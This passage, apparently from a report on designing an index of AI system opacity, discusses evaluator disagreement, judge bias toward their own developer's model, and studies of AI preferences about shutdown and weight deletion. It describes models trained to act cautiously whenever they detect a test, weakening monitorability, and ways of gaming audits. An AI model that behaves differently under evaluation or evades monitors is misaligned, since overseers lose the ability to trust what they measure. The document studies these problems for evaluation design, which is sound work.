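Subtracting an offset doesn't correct for evaluators who spread their scores more widely. Suppose A and B agree that a system is well above average, but A expresses this as 2 extra points and B as 4. The gap would look like an interaction. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found that nine language models differed from human raters in how they used the scale as well as in strictness. They used Rasch models, a family of statistical models from educational testing that put raters and the things they rate on one common scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives a typical equation, here for the odds that a summary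 gets a score of c + 1 instead of c:

log odds = quality of the summary − rater's strictness − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for that step

This version assumes the same thresholds for every rater in a group, so it would not correct the gap between A and B, though a model with separate thresholds for each rater could. The equation also has no interaction term, so an analyst would have to look for the interaction in scores that the model predicts badly.

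Even a well-estimated interaction between system and evaluator can have causes other than opacity. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and asked four AI models to respond. Four judges from the same companies as the models then decided whether each response dealt properly with the gap. Judges tended to favour their own company's model, even after adjustment for each judge's general leniency. The advantage was about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5, enough to change which model looked safest. This interaction has nothing to do with how hard the responses were to understand. The organisers should exclude evaluators with ties to a developer, but differences in evaluators' evidence or definitions would still contribute to the interaction.

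A judge's strictness is also measured only relative to the panel. The four judges accepted 66 to 84 percent of a sample of responses, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52 percent. Comparing the judges only with one another would not show that all four were more lenient than that clinician.

### A trial with question formats

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) made a similar calculation using question formats instead of evaluators. The study asked eight AI models about 15 matters, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, in five formats with five repeats each. One format asked a model to choose between two outcomes. Another offered points and measured how severe an attached consequence had to be before the model stopped taking them.

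Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6 percent depended on the format. Some dependence would appear by chance, so Hung ran the same calculation on simulated data in which the format made no difference. The result averaged 28 percent and exceeded 36.5 percent in one simulation in 20. A disagreement index should come with a similar baseline, because without one readers can't tell whether a figure such as 30 percent is higher than chance would produce.

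The interaction between model and format also varied greatly by subject. On Hung's standardised scale, its variance was 0.047 for questions about human oversight and 0.683 for questions about deleting a model's weights. An index based on this variance would make the models look more than 14 times as opaque on questions about deletion.

That conclusion would be doubtful, because the formats may not measure the same thing. Asking models to choose and asking them to predict their own choices produced almost identical rankings of the outcomes (a correlation of 0.99), but the ranking from choosing had a correlation of −0.29 with the ranking from one of the formats based on costs. A model may also have no settled preference about its weights, in which case there is nothing for outsiders to discover.

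Hung excluded three of the eight models from the main calculation because they gave too many unusable answers. One was Claude, which refused 18.4 percent of the time. An index that required a complete set of scores could likewise exclude the systems that evaluators found hardest to study, so the organisers should report how often evaluators failed to reach a verdict.

Adding formats would increase reliability much more than adding repeats. Hung estimated reliability, the share of the variance in a model's preferences that a fresh set of formats and repeats would reproduce, at 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

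### How many evaluators an index needs

Panels of three or four institutes are too small to measure disagreement about one system. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical error in the estimated variance is √(2 / (N − 1)), the formula given earlier for raters. That is 100 percent with three evaluators, 50 percent with nine, and 20 percent with 51.

For system Z, the corrected variance from three evaluators is 4, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the true variance is 1.1 to 158. With the same figure from nine evaluators, the interval would be 1.8 to 14.7. These intervals include repeat noise, so the estimate of the interaction alone is even more uncertain.

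Comparing two systems is also difficult. With three evaluators, one system's variance would have to be 39 times the other's for the difference to be statistically significant, and with nine, about 4.4 times.

Testing only a few systems causes a similar problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how well the differences between five models' safety scores would hold up with other benchmarks and other scaffolds, the software that runs a model during a test. The estimated reliability was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879, so the measure could be anything from useless to good.

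Adding AI judges is a cheap way to enlarge a panel, but they may add little independent opinion. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in its title. The formula puts the error with sixteen evaluators at 37 percent. But if the sixteen share most of their mistakes, their disagreement will be far too small, even though it is measured fairly precisely.

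Bond studies had even fewer raters per bond, usually two, for which the formula gives an error of 141 percent. They reduced this error by averaging over many bonds. If Morgan's 848 bank bonds were independent, averaging over them would reduce the error to about 5 percent, which is precise enough to compare banks as a group with other companies.

AI researchers could compare groups in the same way, such as 50 models that show their reasoning and 50 that don't. With three evaluators judging each model, the error in each group's estimated variance would be about 14 percent at best, and the study could reliably detect a difference if one group's variance was around 1.75 times the other's. The study would actually need more models, because many are closely related and would not count as independent cases.

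### Testing whether the index measures opacity

A valid index should usually fall when evaluators get wider access to the same system. The planted-fault experiment proposed earlier could test this by randomly assigning evaluators to three or more levels of access and giving them all the same working time. Two levels would be too few, because disagreement can rise before it falls as access widens.

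Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest which questions to use. The researchers trained small neural networks as auditors and varied what the networks could see. In one task, the auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors. In another task, the auditors had to detect whether a developer had secretly substituted the model's response to a different input. Those that saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, and a deeper view generally helped.

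Wider access should therefore lower the index for the substitution question and barely change it for the fairness question. If the index fell equally for both, the likely cause would be something other than reduced opacity, such as evaluators feeling more confident after seeing more.

More access doesn't always improve accuracy, though. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the lie detectors with full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, more access to the model's internals made them less accurate, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the original lies. A panel of similar detectors might agree more as its access increased and still be wrong.

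The index should also predict surprises, such as a serious fault that most of the panel had considered unlikely. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) studied a panel of AI financial forecasters and found that an asset's past volatility was a good guide to how hard its returns were to predict. Once volatility was accounted for, the panel's disagreement had no clear link with the size of its errors. A disagreement index for AI systems would likewise have to improve on simpler predictors, including the panel's average verdict and the system's abilities.

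The same paper recommends fixing all definitions and thresholds before collecting new cases. Otherwise, researchers could decide afterward what counts as a surprise and find one for almost any system. The test would also need many systems. If surprises followed 20 percent of low-index releases and 40 percent of high-index ones, researchers would need about 80 systems in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to adjust for popularity, because people find more faults in widely used systems.

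Researchers can also test whether the index matches other signs of opacity. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening. A valid index should tend to be higher for models whose visible reasoning reveals less about what they do. Researchers should compare models of similar ability, because newer and more capable models might score higher on both the index and the other signs of opacity for unrelated reasons.

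### How developers and evaluators could game it

If regulators restricted systems with a high index, developers could lower it without making their systems easier to understand. The simplest way would be to limit evaluators' access, since in the model of Barron and colleagues, evaluators with worse private information can agree more. A developer could also give every evaluator the same persuasive briefing, or train a model to respond with uniform caution whenever it detects a test. A developer with enough money could try several versions on a private panel and submit the one that caused the least disagreement.

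Evaluators might help a developer game the index. Staufer and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to game audits and influence how auditors report them. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* draws a comparison with a field experiment on environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which reports were less reliable when firms chose and paid their own auditors. Sealing the verdicts would not fully prevent this, because an evaluator who wants more work can guess which score the developer and the other evaluators expect.

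An evaluator could also manipulate the index upward. If eight evaluators score a system 6 and a ninth, who wants it restricted, gives it a 10, the variance rises from 0 to about 1.8. This makes the system look opaque, but an observer might not suspect the ninth evaluator of intending that, because a 10 is praise.

A regulator could draw evaluators at random from an approved pool, pay them from a common fund and secretly include systems with planted faults among those they test. It should reward evaluators for finding the faults and never for agreeing with one another. The regulator would also have to decide how much access evaluators get, because a developer could otherwise show too little to all of them, even if they were chosen at random. If the regulator used a high index only as a reason to investigate, developers would have less incentive to cheat, though a developer with something to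 hide would still prefer a low index.

### Reporting error, access and disclosure separately

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by publishing simpler measures side by side.

| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' mean error | Includes mistakes that they all share | Requires known answers, from planted faults or later events |
| Access | Shows what the evaluators had a chance to find | Doesn't show whether they found it |
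| Disclosure | Needs no panel of evaluators | Can't cover what the developer doesn't know |
| Disagreement index | Available before anyone knows the right answer | Misses shared mistakes and needs a large panel or many systems |

Keeping the measures separate makes each one easier to interpret. A low index is reassuring if the evaluators had deep access and made few errors on planted faults, but it means very little if they could only chat with the model and nobody has checked their accuracy. Combining the measures into one score would hide that difference and let a developer make up for poor access with a long public report.

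Disclosure is the easiest of these to improve now. Reuel and colleagues compared matched reports and found that outside testers reported 16.6 percent of the settings needed to reproduce a result, while developers reported none.

The index would take more work to produce than the error, access and disclosure figures. If nine evaluators each judged one new system and ten reference systems three times, they would carry out 297 assessments. They could reuse the reference results for a while, but each further system would still take 27 assessments. The extra work is worthwhile only if the index predicts surprises that the other figures would miss.
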